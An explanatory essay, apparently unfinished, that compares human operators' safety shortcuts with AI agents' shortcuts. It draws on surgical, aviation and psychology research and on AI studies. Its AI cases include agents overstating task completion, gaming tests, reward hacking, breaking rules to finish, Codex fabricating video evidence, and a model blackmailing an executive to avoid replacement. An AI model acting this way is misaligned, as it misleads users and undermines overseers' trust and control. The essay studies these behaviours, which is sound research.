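# Human time pressure and the origins of shortcuts in AI agents

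## What is being compared, and what is claimed?

Operators sometimes skip part of their safety-critical work when time is short. An operator here is a person who runs or supervises a system in which mistakes can cause harm, such as a pilot, a nurse or a plant controller. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading their results. Agents now show behaviour that looks similar, sometimes presenting a job as finished when they never did part of it. The likeness may be superficial, since machines cannot get tired or frustrated in the way that people do, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Whether it is depends on what causes shortcuts in people and in agents.

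### Two cases

Surgical teams in much of the world use the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008. Its last stage is a short debrief before the patient leaves the room. In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and found that the debrief rarely took place. Staff had to get the room ready for the next patient, and the surgeon had often already left. Yet the debrief boxes in the electronic record were always ticked. Nurses often ticked every box on the form before the first incision, partly because they could be asked weeks later to correct a blank box as an error.

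Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, measured the same gap in Copenhagen. In 45 filmed operations, the teams completed 47% of the checklist items on average, while the patients' records showed 89%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so silent checks may account for some of the difference.

The second case comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents (agents that write and run software) can build other agents. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had to deliver a program that repairs code. In its final report, the model wrote that the program produced the required output on both development cases. But the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. As in the operating theatre, a check was recorded without being done where it was needed.

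*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a sample of real sessions between developers and coding agents. It compared 435 work reports with the record of what the agent had done, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or failed to support. That figure also includes misread results and faulty technical explanations, so it is not a rate of shortcuts. But in a separate set of 339 claims, which agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

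Results from other tests are milder. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small code repositories, each containing a right thing to do, a shortcut that makes the work look finished and a hidden check. In 12 runs, most of the agents never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. We cannot learn much about long sessions with real developers from a dozen runs on one-line instructions, so the two sets of figures do not really conflict.

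### Four kinds of shortcut

A shortcut means leaving out or replacing part of the wanted work while the result still counts as finished or someone presents it as finished. An agent that stops halfway and says so has not taken a shortcut. *AgentSWE* lists 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. In the parts of the test where agents built or improved other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to be finished.

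**Skipped checks.** In August 2008 a Spanair airliner crashed while taking off from Madrid. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) summarises the official findings that, after an hour's delay, the pilots skipped critical checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The copilot recited the correct flap settings without checking them, according to the encyclopaedia article *Spanair Flight 5022*. The crew got no alert because the warning system was not working. Skipped checks are common, and most end less badly. A presentation on the safety website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists 194 checklist errors that observers recorded in cockpits. In 50 of them the crew omitted an item or did not complete it, and in 36 a pilot answered a checklist prompt without looking.

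**Early stopping** means ending the work before it is complete. In nine of the 45 operations in Copenhagen, the team never carried out the closing stage of the checklist. A coding agent does the equivalent when it announces that a feature is finished but has built only part of it.

**Gaming the test** means satisfying whatever measures the work without doing the work. In a clear example from *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents for a software library, a reusable component for other programs. When the agents could run the tests as they worked, they wrote the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library itself unused or missing. The hospital's tick boxes are partly an example too, because the hospital reported compliance from the form and nobody audited the work it recorded.

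**Breaking a rule to finish.** In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) set up tasks in which a rule stood in the way of the goal. In one, a policy forbade flights, but the user could not meet a deadline without one. Some of these tasks had no valid solution, and the right response was to refuse and explain why. In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) gives a human example from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A saw operator lost a thumb after pushing boards past the blade with his fingers, against instructions, instead of using the push stick provided.

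Only some of these behaviours save work. Skipping a check or stopping early nearly always does, and so did the saw operator's habit. Gaming a test or breaking a rule can take more work than honest effort would. An agent that plans a forbidden flight does more work than one that declines. A programmer's essay, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a more striking case. The programmer asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. When the programmer asked for a video as proof, Codex built an artificial browser environment and used it, rather than the real program, to produce a convincing video of the bug appearing after that change. Admitting that it had not found the change would have taken one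 sentence. This is one anecdote, but a wish to save effort cannot explain it, and any account of agents' shortcuts has to cover such cases as well as skipped tests.

### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Hollnagel (2009) gives a well-known account of the work-saving kinds of shortcut in *The ETTO Principle*, which argues that people and organisations practically always trade efficiency against thoroughness. Erik Hollnagel is a psychologist who has worked on safety in nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. He had described the idea online by January 2006, when Vinson (2006) discussed it in a blog post, *Failures and ETTO*. Time and effort that a person spends preparing an activity (recognising the situation, planning, checking) are not available for carrying it out. People lean towards efficiency when output matters most and towards thoroughness when safety matters most. They cannot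 maximise both, and an activity with too little of either will fail.

People mostly manage the trade-off with rules of thumb. Hollnagel lists some of them in a 2013 slide set: it looks fine; it is normally OK, so there is no need to check; someone else will check it later; someone else has checked it already. Each saves only a little, but the savings add up. In one example, an air traffic controller uses a shortened, non-standard phrase that takes about 3.0 seconds, while the official phrase takes 4.7. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, controllers make some 700 transmissions an hour, so saving one second on each would free more than 11 minutes of every hour.

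Hollnagel regards this trade-off as normal and necessary, not as misconduct. It works in the great majority of cases, so nobody investigates it. The saw operator had done the same thing about twenty times a day for three months without injury. When the outcome is bad, other people decide in hindsight that the person should have been more thorough.

People also have a reason to save time when no deadline is pressing. Hollnagel argues in the book that it makes sense to finish early and keep some slack, because people seldom know exactly how long a job will take or when something will interrupt it. The slack gives them time to deal with the next demand and to think about how the work is going. On this account, people economise because their resources are limited and uncertain. They may feel strained, but the definition does not require it.

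Hollnagel's book calls the trade-off a characteristic of people, because they are flexible and intelligent, and therefore of organisations too. Machines cannot make it "unless it is part of their design or programming". Even then, Hollnagel considers it different because it is algorithmic and not heuristic, meaning that the machine follows a fixed procedure, while a person uses judgement and rough rules. A chess program that stops searching after ten seconds does give up thoroughness for speed, but a programmer chose that limit. Hollnagel also suggests that any living system with some awareness of its own existence will show the trade-off in some form.

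The principle is easy to apply to the people who use AI. Surfing Complexity's *Caveat promptor* (2025), a blog post, applies it to software developers, who have to decide how thorough to be when agents can produce large amounts of code for them. It is harder to say whether the agent itself makes such a trade-off. Hollnagel's 2009 passage does not fit today's agents very well, because engineers design the training that leads a language model to check its work or move on, but do not write rules for when it should do either.

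### How an agent works

A language model continues text. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Before the model processes text, software converts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Model providers charge by the number of tokens processed. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

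The model keeps no memory between one call and the next. To carry on a conversation, the software around the model has to send it the whole conversation again each time. This software is the harness, and it is what turns a model into an agent:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, in an agreed format.
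3. The harness finds the request in the text, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops it.

An agent has limited resources in a literal sense. Every file it reads and every test it runs takes up part of the context window and adds to the cost of each later step, although providers offer a discount on text they have processed recently. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and many harnesses let the user adjust how much. More reasoning tends to give better results on hard problems but uses more tokens.

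Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model makes many attempts at tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person who gives a response a thumbs-up, a second model, or a program that runs tests on the finished code. The score always depends on what the grader can detect. When a model learns to score well without doing what the task was meant to require, researchers call it reward hacking. Gaming the test is the same behaviour as the user sees it, whether or not training caused it.

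### The argument

The claim that agents must have their own reasons for taking shortcuts can be set out in three lines:

1. AI agents have no felt workload, the effort and strain that a person experiences in meeting the demands of a task, and they do not tire.
2. Operators take shortcuts because of felt workload and fatigue.
3. Therefore agents take shortcuts for different reasons.

Schneier and Sanders come close to both premises. They write that human mistakes rise and fall with fatigue and distraction, and that machines lack human fatigue. However, they are discussing mistakes in general, and they draw the practical lesson that a user can ask a model the same question many times, which a person would not tolerate. Jiang and Tang apply a version of the first premise to agents under constraint. They call it "agentic pressure" when an agent's options narrow and it can no longer both reach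 the goal and keep the rules, for instance because a step limit leaves too few steps for the required checks. They state that this pressure arises between the agent and its environment and is not a psychological state of the model.

If the first premise is true, strain and tiredness cannot make an agent skip a test. Showing that agents and operators differ also requires a fairly strong form of the second premise, that felt states account for most human shortcuts. If people also cut corners for reasons that have little to do with how they feel, agents could share those reasons without feeling anything. The first premise is also ambiguous. It may mean that agents have no experiences, or that nothing inside them plays the role that strain plays in a person. The second reading is much easier to test.

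If agents' shortcuts come from somewhere else, there are four main candidates. The first is reward for completion: training may favour answers that look finished over answers in which the agent admits a gap. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility and note that honest reporting is harder to measure than working code. The second is token and cost limits, since developers have reasons to make agents brief and checks use tokens. The third is context exhaustion, in which a long task fills the context window and the agent loses track of what remains or wraps up early. The fourth is imitation. Models learn from text by people who skip checks, stop early and write that everything works, and the models may reproduce these habits. In that case, even if the agent never tires, its shortcuts would have a human origin.

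## How does pressure lead people to cut corners?

Research on people describes at least five routes from pressure to a shortcut: too little time for the task, a tendency to avoid effort, fatigue, production pressure from managers and pay, and learning from shortcuts that went unpunished. Several of them can act on the same nurse at once. People under pressure usually do feel something, but that doesn't show that the feeling causes the shortcut. For each route, we can ask whether the person would still take the shortcut if they faced the same limits and rewards but felt nothing. This matters for AI agents because the claim that they must have their own reasons for taking shortcuts assumes that human operators take theirs mainly because they feel pressed or tired.

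### Too little time for the task

An operator who has twenty minutes for a thirty-minute job will not do all of it properly, however calm they are. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) examined what people drop when time is short. Sixteen Duke University students chose one gamble from each set of four. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, with payoffs of up to $9.99. The screen hid the probabilities and payoffs behind 20 boxes. Students opened the boxes one at a time with a mouse, and the computer recorded which they opened, in what order and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half with a 15-second limit.

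The students opened an average of 35.0 boxes per choice without a limit and 16.7 with it. Under the limit, they also spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome. Some switched from studying one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on one outcome, but this shift was small and only borderline statistically significant. In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They sped up and opened fewer boxes, but kept their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first work faster, then skip some information, and change their method only if that is not enough. This order is best treated as a hypothesis, because the first experiment had only 16 students and the second only ten.

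Dropping information did less harm than one might expect. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always picking the gamble with the highest expected value, the students scored 0.62 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. Nearly all of the gap came from the first half of the session, and in the second half they did about as well in 15 seconds as with unlimited time.

The same report includes a computer simulation of ten decision rules. The time limit was a maximum number of elementary operations, such as reading or comparing values. The most thorough rule multiplies every value by its importance and adds up the results. With no limit it scored 1.0 by definition, but with only 50 operations its accuracy fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, probably because it ran out of operations before looking at every option. A cruder rule starts with the most important attribute, discards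 every option below a cut-off, then moves to the next attribute. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and under the tightest limit it was the best of the ten rules in three of the four types of problem.

Lack of time can lead to shortcuts without any feeling of being hurried. In the simulation, the time limit alone made the shortcut the better choice for a decision rule, which feels no hurry. The students may well have felt hurried, and perhaps that helped them change their approach, but the experiment did not measure it.

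### Effort as a cost

People also save effort when they have plenty of time. Researchers often measure how demanding people find a task with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of infusion pumps, describes it as the most widely used instrument of its kind. After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the version printed in *Does mental exertion alter maximal muscle activation?*, the question on temporal demand begins "How much time pressure did you feel". The original method also weighted the six ratings, but most researchers now use them unweighted.

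A high score shows that someone found the work demanding, but that experience may not be why they skipped a check. A heavy task can both raise the score and leave them short of time.

Experiments in which people choose their own task come closer to the cause. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) ran six of these in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In the best-known version, participants choose between two cues, each leading to a simple judgement about a number, such as whether it is odd or even. One cue is harder because it makes them switch more often between two kinds of judgement. The researchers do not tell participants this, but *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* notes that several work it out and may then avoid the harder cue more.

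*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that 811 people doing this task picked the easier cue 65% of the time. They got 93% of answers right on the harder version and 95% on the easier one, and people with higher IQs avoided the harder version slightly more. These results are hard to explain if people avoid only what they find too difficult. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* says that Kool's participants preferred the easier option even when both options took the same time and carried the same risk of error, so people aren't simply trying to finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in three experiments in which 199 people chose which pairs of gambles to decide between.

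*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Myers and colleagues, 2013) offers one explanation of why effort counts as a cost. The mental processes that people use for concentration and control can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the next-best use. For example, a nurse who concentrates on a checklist cannot give the same attention to preparing for the next patient. Kurzban and colleagues describe effort as the "felt output" of weighing these costs and benefits, and think that this feeling moves the person to put less into the current task.

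In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) argue that no single definition of cost explains the feeling of effort. Reading a dull book stops feeling like an effort once the book becomes gripping, even though the reader is still missing the same television programme. This suggests that effort depends on how the task compares with the alternatives. But cycling up a steep hill to a party remains an effort however good the party promises to be. They propose instead that people feel effort when they resist a signal such as boredom, pain or fatigue. If so, an operator who gives in to boredom and skips a check feels no effort at that moment, while a bored colleague who carries on checking does. Their argument is about the nature of the feeling and does not cast doubt on the finding that people avoid demanding tasks.

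Some evidence suggests that feelings influence these choices. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people who reported more discomfort during a memory task were less willing to repeat it, but their ratings of effort did not predict their willingness. *Cognitive Control* cites work in which people's ratings of satisfaction, confidence and effort were better than objective measures at predicting whether they would repeat a task. These findings conflict on ratings of effort, and both are correlational, but they make it plausible that mental effort deters people partly because of how the task feels.

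It can also work without discomfort. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an artificial agent from two neural networks. One learns a simple set of habits, and the other overrides them when necessary. Training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the habits, L(π | π₀) measures how far the agent's actual behaviour departs from them, and λ sets how much the two costs count. They tested it on the Stroop task, in which one has to name the colour of a printed word and ignore what the word says. It is harder when the word "red" appears in blue. When the agent could choose between blocks of trials with many or few such conflicts, it preferred few, as people do. The researchers had included the complexity cost to help the agent handle new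 tasks, and had not trained it to avoid demanding ones.

So effort can lead to shortcuts even in a system that feels nothing, as long as something in the system penalizes actions that need extra processing. This does not show that the human brain works the same way.

### Fatigue

Hand-washing provides some of the largest-scale evidence that people follow rules less well as a shift goes on. Hengchen Dai and three colleagues analysed 13.7 million occasions on which more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals should have washed their hands, as UCLA Anderson Review reports. They did so about 43% of the time in the first hour of work and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on the US government's patient safety website AHRQ PSNet. Compliance fell faster on more intense shifts, as Knowledge at Wharton explains,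 and was better after longer breaks.

Researchers disagree about why performance falls. Roy Baumeister's strength model holds that self-control uses up a finite resource, so a tired person has less left. Kurzban and colleagues reject the idea that a physical resource runs down. They argue that carrying on becomes less worthwhile compared with doing something else, so the person is still able to do the work but less willing. In the simplest versions of these accounts, a sudden rise in the stakes should restore performance only if the person had become unwilling. Baumeister's more recent work is closer to Kurzban's view. André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019), in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, attribute fatigue mainly to weaker connections in the brain networks that support effortful control, and treat this as a drawback that the person weighs up.

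The hand-washing study does not settle the dispute. Its figures fit reduced willingness fairly well, since a nurse at the end of a shift still knows how to wash her hands. In Infection Control Today, Dai suggests that tired staff keep up with their main tasks, such as assessing patients and giving out medicines, but wash their hands less often because they see it as less important. But the same article describes longer time off as restoring workers' "executive resources", which is closer to Baumeister's view.

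It is also uncertain whether long hours make people's decisions worse. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day. However, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most such studies look for patterns in existing records without fixing the analysis in advance, which leaves researchers free to interpret many different patterns as fatigue.

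Andersson and colleagues fixed their analysis before seeing the data from 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. Calls reached the 174 nurses more or less at random. In the afternoon, nurses nearing the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. On average, the first group had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the second had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. If fatigue mattered, the first group should have relied more on their usual urgency rating for each kind of complaint and chosen more urgent ratings to be safe, but they did neither. A comparison of calls before and after breaks also found no effect, and in all the main tests the data favoured "no difference" by a factor of more than 22.

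These results may be compatible with the hand-washing study. One possible reason is that rating the urgency of a call is a nurse's main task, which Dai expects tired staff to protect, while washing hands is a side task. Many safety checks are side tasks too. However, the hand-washing study is observational, so something else that changes during a shift might explain part of the decline. Both studies also used time at work as a proxy for fatigue, without collecting people's own reports of how tired they felt.

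Whether fatigue requires a feeling therefore depends on whether work runs down a resource or reduces the willingness to continue. If a resource runs down, performance will suffer whether or not anyone notices. If willingness falls, feelings probably play a part in people, as they seem to with effort. In either case, work has to change the worker in a way that makes further work harder or less attractive. Something that feels nothing could have this problem too, but only if working changes it in that way.

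### Production pressure

Operators rarely choose their own deadlines and staffing levels. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how such conditions lead whole organisations towards accidents. He pictures everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the company fails economically, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Management demands efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

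People can cut corners without deciding to be unsafe. Rasmussen compares the small daily variations in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. People try slightly different ways of doing a job and learn which are cheaper or easier, so over time their work drifts toward those. Safety campaigns push against this drift only while the organisation keeps them up.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram traces the accident to decisions in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the running of the ship. Trucks were overweight, there were too many passengers, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure. People in each area were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. The analysis covers one accident, chosen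 because it ended badly, so it cannot show how often such pressure leads to harm.

The demands on staff may also conflict from the start. A slide set by Hollnagel lists the goals of a European air traffic programme: three times the capacity, ten times the safety, half the cost and 10% less environmental impact. It also notes that about 75 clinical guidelines and policies apply to emergency surgery on a broken hip. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike simply by following them exactly. He considers many violations quite rational, given the workload and the time available.

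Pay can have the same effect without a deadline. *When time is money* describes two experiments in which taking longer reduced what participants could earn. Participants mostly adapted well, but their expected earnings were lower when the goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. Paying workers per completed job creates a similar situation, because time spent checking reduces their earnings.

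Production pressure often works through feelings, such as fear of a manager or worry about losing a job. But it can work without feelings on anyone who responds to targets and rewards and can find easier ways to meet them.

### Learning from shortcuts that went unpunished

In *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, Zohar and Erev (2007) explain why safety in routine work depends largely on supervisors' pressures and rewards, and less on self-preservation. They identify three tendencies that lead people to give routine risks too little weight. People discount the later benefits of a safety check, which takes time now. They rely on recent experience, which usually doesn't include rare accidents. They also give less weight to benefits that go to others, as when hand-washing protects the patient.

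A worked example shows how misleading experience can be. Suppose that skipping a certain check causes an incident once in 200 times, and that each skip carries the same risk regardless of what happened before. The probability that 100 skips pass without incident is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of workers who skip the check 100 times will see nothing go wrong. If they judge by their last 20 skips, about 90% will see no problems, so workers mostly notice the time they save.

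Yet skipping the check may lose more time than it saves. Suppose the check takes one minute, one skip in 200 leads to an incident, and an incident takes up eight hours of work. Each skip then saves one minute but loses 480/200 = 2.4 minutes on average. Most workers will not find this out in their first 100 skips.

The saw operator in Hollnagel's example had sawed without the push stick more than 1,500 times before his accident. If the risk of injury had been one in 2,000 each time, he would have had a 47% chance of sawing 1,500 boards unhurt. But at twenty boards a day, that risk would mean an injury about every 100 working days. We cannot work out the true risk from a single case. The example does show, though, that a person can do something dangerous many times without getting hurt.

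Good safety design can make the problem worse. Rasmussen points out that when a system has several layers of protection, breaking one has no visible effect. If a second check catches 90% of the errors in the example above, only one skip in 2,000 leads to an incident, and 95% of workers will get through 100 skips without an incident. But if a colleague starts skipping the second check, the risk goes back to one in 200, and neither of them will see any change until something goes wrong.

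People respond to danger they can see. James Beck, a psychologist quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), found that workers in highly dangerous places take many precautions, which offsets the risk, while workers in moderately dangerous places take fewer, often too few to prevent accidents. In routine work, people may not think about the danger at all. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes such people as running risks without deciding to take them.

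To learn to cut corners this way, a person only has to become more likely to skip a check after each skip that saves time, and less likely after an incident. Because incidents are rare, the habit will usually grow stronger. The person may also feel relief at finishing early or annoyance at a pointless check, but the habit can form without these feelings. Reinforcement learning in AI works in a similar way.

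### Which routes need a feeling?

None of the five causes of corner-cutting clearly requires feelings. Lack of time, production pressure and learning from past success could all affect something without feelings, as long as it has limited resources, responds to rewards or changes its behaviour according to results. Effort could too, if processing uses up limited resources. Fatigue is the most doubtful, because it requires a worker that gets worse with use, and because people's drop in willingness may depend on how they feel.

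The argument's second premise is therefore too strong, and the conclusion does not follow. Felt workload and tiredness probably contribute to many human shortcuts, but people would still take shortcuts without them.

Production pressure and learning also help explain shortcuts that take extra work. If a hospital rewards complete records, staff have a reason to spend time filling them in, even when they could have done the check in the same time.

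## Do AI agents have anything like felt pressure or fatigue?

The statement that AI agents feel no workload and do not tire makes three claims: agents experience nothing, nothing inside them plays the role that felt pressure plays in a person, and work does not deplete them. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. A car uses up its fuel but presumably feels nothing, and a system might react to pressure much as a person does without experiencing anything or running down. The evidence is fairly good on depletion, mixed on whether anything plays the role of felt pressure, and almost non-existent on experience.

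### Does work deplete anything?

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model works on a task. To produce each token, the model uses the weights and the text so far to compute temporary values called activations, and from these a probability for every possible next token. Given the same text, the model will assign practically the same probabilities on its first task and on its millionth. An engineer could stop an agent eight hours into a job, move the conversation to another computer running the same model, and let the agent carry on as before.

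A nurse at the end of a 12-hour shift is still tired when she sees her next patient, and she needs rest to recover. But an agent's new session contains nothing from the last one unless the harness saved text, such as notes or a summary, and includes it in the new input. Developers may later train a model on records of its work, but that produces a new version of the model.

An AI model has nothing like the limited reserve of self-control that Baumeister's strength model attributes to people. An agent does use up its context window and its budget. Models can also perform worse when the context is very long, but starting a new session with a short summary removes the long text at once.

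A model's weights do not change during a session, but the conversation does, and it affects everything the model writes next. If we count the conversation as part of the agent, the agent could in principle tire during a session, because its earlier work could make later work harder. Unlike human tiredness, this would go away if the text were deleted.

### How researchers looked for emotions in Claude

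Researchers can test whether anything in a model plays the role of felt pressure by recording and changing its activations. The most detailed attempt is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expected the model to represent emotions because it had learned to predict text written by people, in which a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

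They began with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and built a vector for each. A vector here is a list of numbers that describes a direction in the model's activations. The method had four steps:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which makes 205,200 stories. The instructions told it never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.
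2. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions: v(emotion) = mean(emotion) − mean(all emotions).
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

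An emotion concept is more active at a given point in a text when the model's activations there line up more closely with that concept's vector. One test varied only the dose in the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means, not only to emotional words.

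These vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

### A token budget and a run of failed tests

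The closest parallel to an operator running out of time comes from a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model had used much of its token budget without finishing the job. It wrote that it was at 501k tokens and needed to be efficient, then turned to the remaining tasks. The "desperate" vector rose at this point and the "happy" vector fell.

This suggests that the model associates a shrinking budget with something like desperation, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts. Sofroniew and colleagues drew such examples from the transcripts in which each vector was most active, so the examples do not show how common the pattern is. In the published snippet, the model keeps working. The researchers did not test whether the increased activity of the "desperate" vector changed how thoroughly it worked.

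Their second example does include a shortcut. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test set an unrealistically short time limit. In one run, Python's built-in function took about 0.0005 seconds to add up 100,000 numbers, five times the limit. The limit applied to how fast the finished code ran. The model had no deadline, so any pressure came from repeated failure, not a shortage of time.

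"Desperate" was fairly low during the first attempt and rose as the tests kept failing. It was especially high when the model considered a trick that relied on the test lists happening to contain evenly spaced numbers. A simple formula gives the sum of such a list without adding up every number, and the model wrote code that looked for this pattern and used the formula. When the tests passed, "desperate" fell, rose a little while the model ran the code again to check it, and then fell further. In another run, similar code checked only ten numbers in each list, so a list that broke the pattern elsewhere would have produced a wrong total without warning.

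### What happened when researchers changed the vectors

A vector that rises before cheating may not cause it. To test whether it does, the researchers added or subtracted vectors while the model worked, a method called steering. The largest change they made here was a tenth of the activations' typical size.

They did this on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could point this out or resort to reward hacking, for instance by changing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. It reward hacked about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly boosted. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with a rate of about 65% when it was suppressed and about 10% when it was boosted.

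The 5% and 65% both come from runs in which the researchers had suppressed a vector, so neither is the model's normal rate. On the summation task, the model cheated in 30% of runs without steering. Half-strength steering towards "desperate" or away from "calm" raised this to 100%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0%.

The model's text did not always reveal the change. With "calm" suppressed, the text included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that boosting "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but that the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. An agent may therefore be influenced by such a state even when it sounds calm, so we cannot rule one out by reading its reports.

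The effect depends on the particular emotion. In a separate test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another AI system and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering and in 72% with "desperate" boosted. Boosting either "sad" or "happy" made blackmail less likely, while suppressing "nervous" made it more likely. So not every negative emotion makes misbehaviour more likely, and nervousness may restrain it.

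In records from the model's training, the negative vectors "unsettled" and "hysterical" were also active when it checked its answers over and over. In one case it announced its final answer of 22 words and then went back to count again. Anxious people also recheck their work repeatedly, which is the opposite of taking a shortcut.

### Can a passing state work like pressure?

Pressure on a person usually lasts, so an operator who is behind schedule stays under pressure even while reading a cheerful message. The emotion vectors in Claude, by contrast, mostly track whichever emotion matters for the current or next stretch of text. While the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to tracking the assistant's. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional people.

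Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker had an emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. The classifier did better than chance on new dialogues of the same kind. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little emotion, and the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training examples. They found no persistent emotional state, although they could have missed one that takes a different form.

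An agent may not need a lasting mood to appear to have one. At every token, the model can draw on the whole conversation, including each failed test, so it could activate its representation of "desperate" again each time. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this explanation.

Anthropic describes two long examples in its 2026 system card, a safety and capability report, for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, researchers asked the model to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. "Desperate" rose as its attempts failed and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. It went over this approach 56 times and finally confidently presented an incorrect proof. In the other, the tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the fault. "Frustrated" peaked early, while "desperate" rose gradually and then fluctuated. Towards the end, the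 model repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

These observations were made without steering, so they do not show that the vectors caused anything, but they do suggest that such a state can build up over a long task. In the proof, the build-up came before a shortcut, while with the broken tool it came as the agent kept trying. Most people would have given up long before the 847th attempt, so the second case does not fit fatigue well.

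It is also unclear whether the length of the work mattered, because each attempt added both text and another failure. A comparison with an equally long run of successful steps would help separate discouragement from anything like tiredness. Sofroniew and colleagues did not study fatigue, although their list of words includes "tired", "weary" and "worn out". They think models probably represent fatigue as a concept, but note that AI assistants rarely express such states outside role-play. A direct test would be to track the vectors for these words over long sessions, then boost them and see whether the agent stops earlier or checks its work less.

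### Sceptical readings

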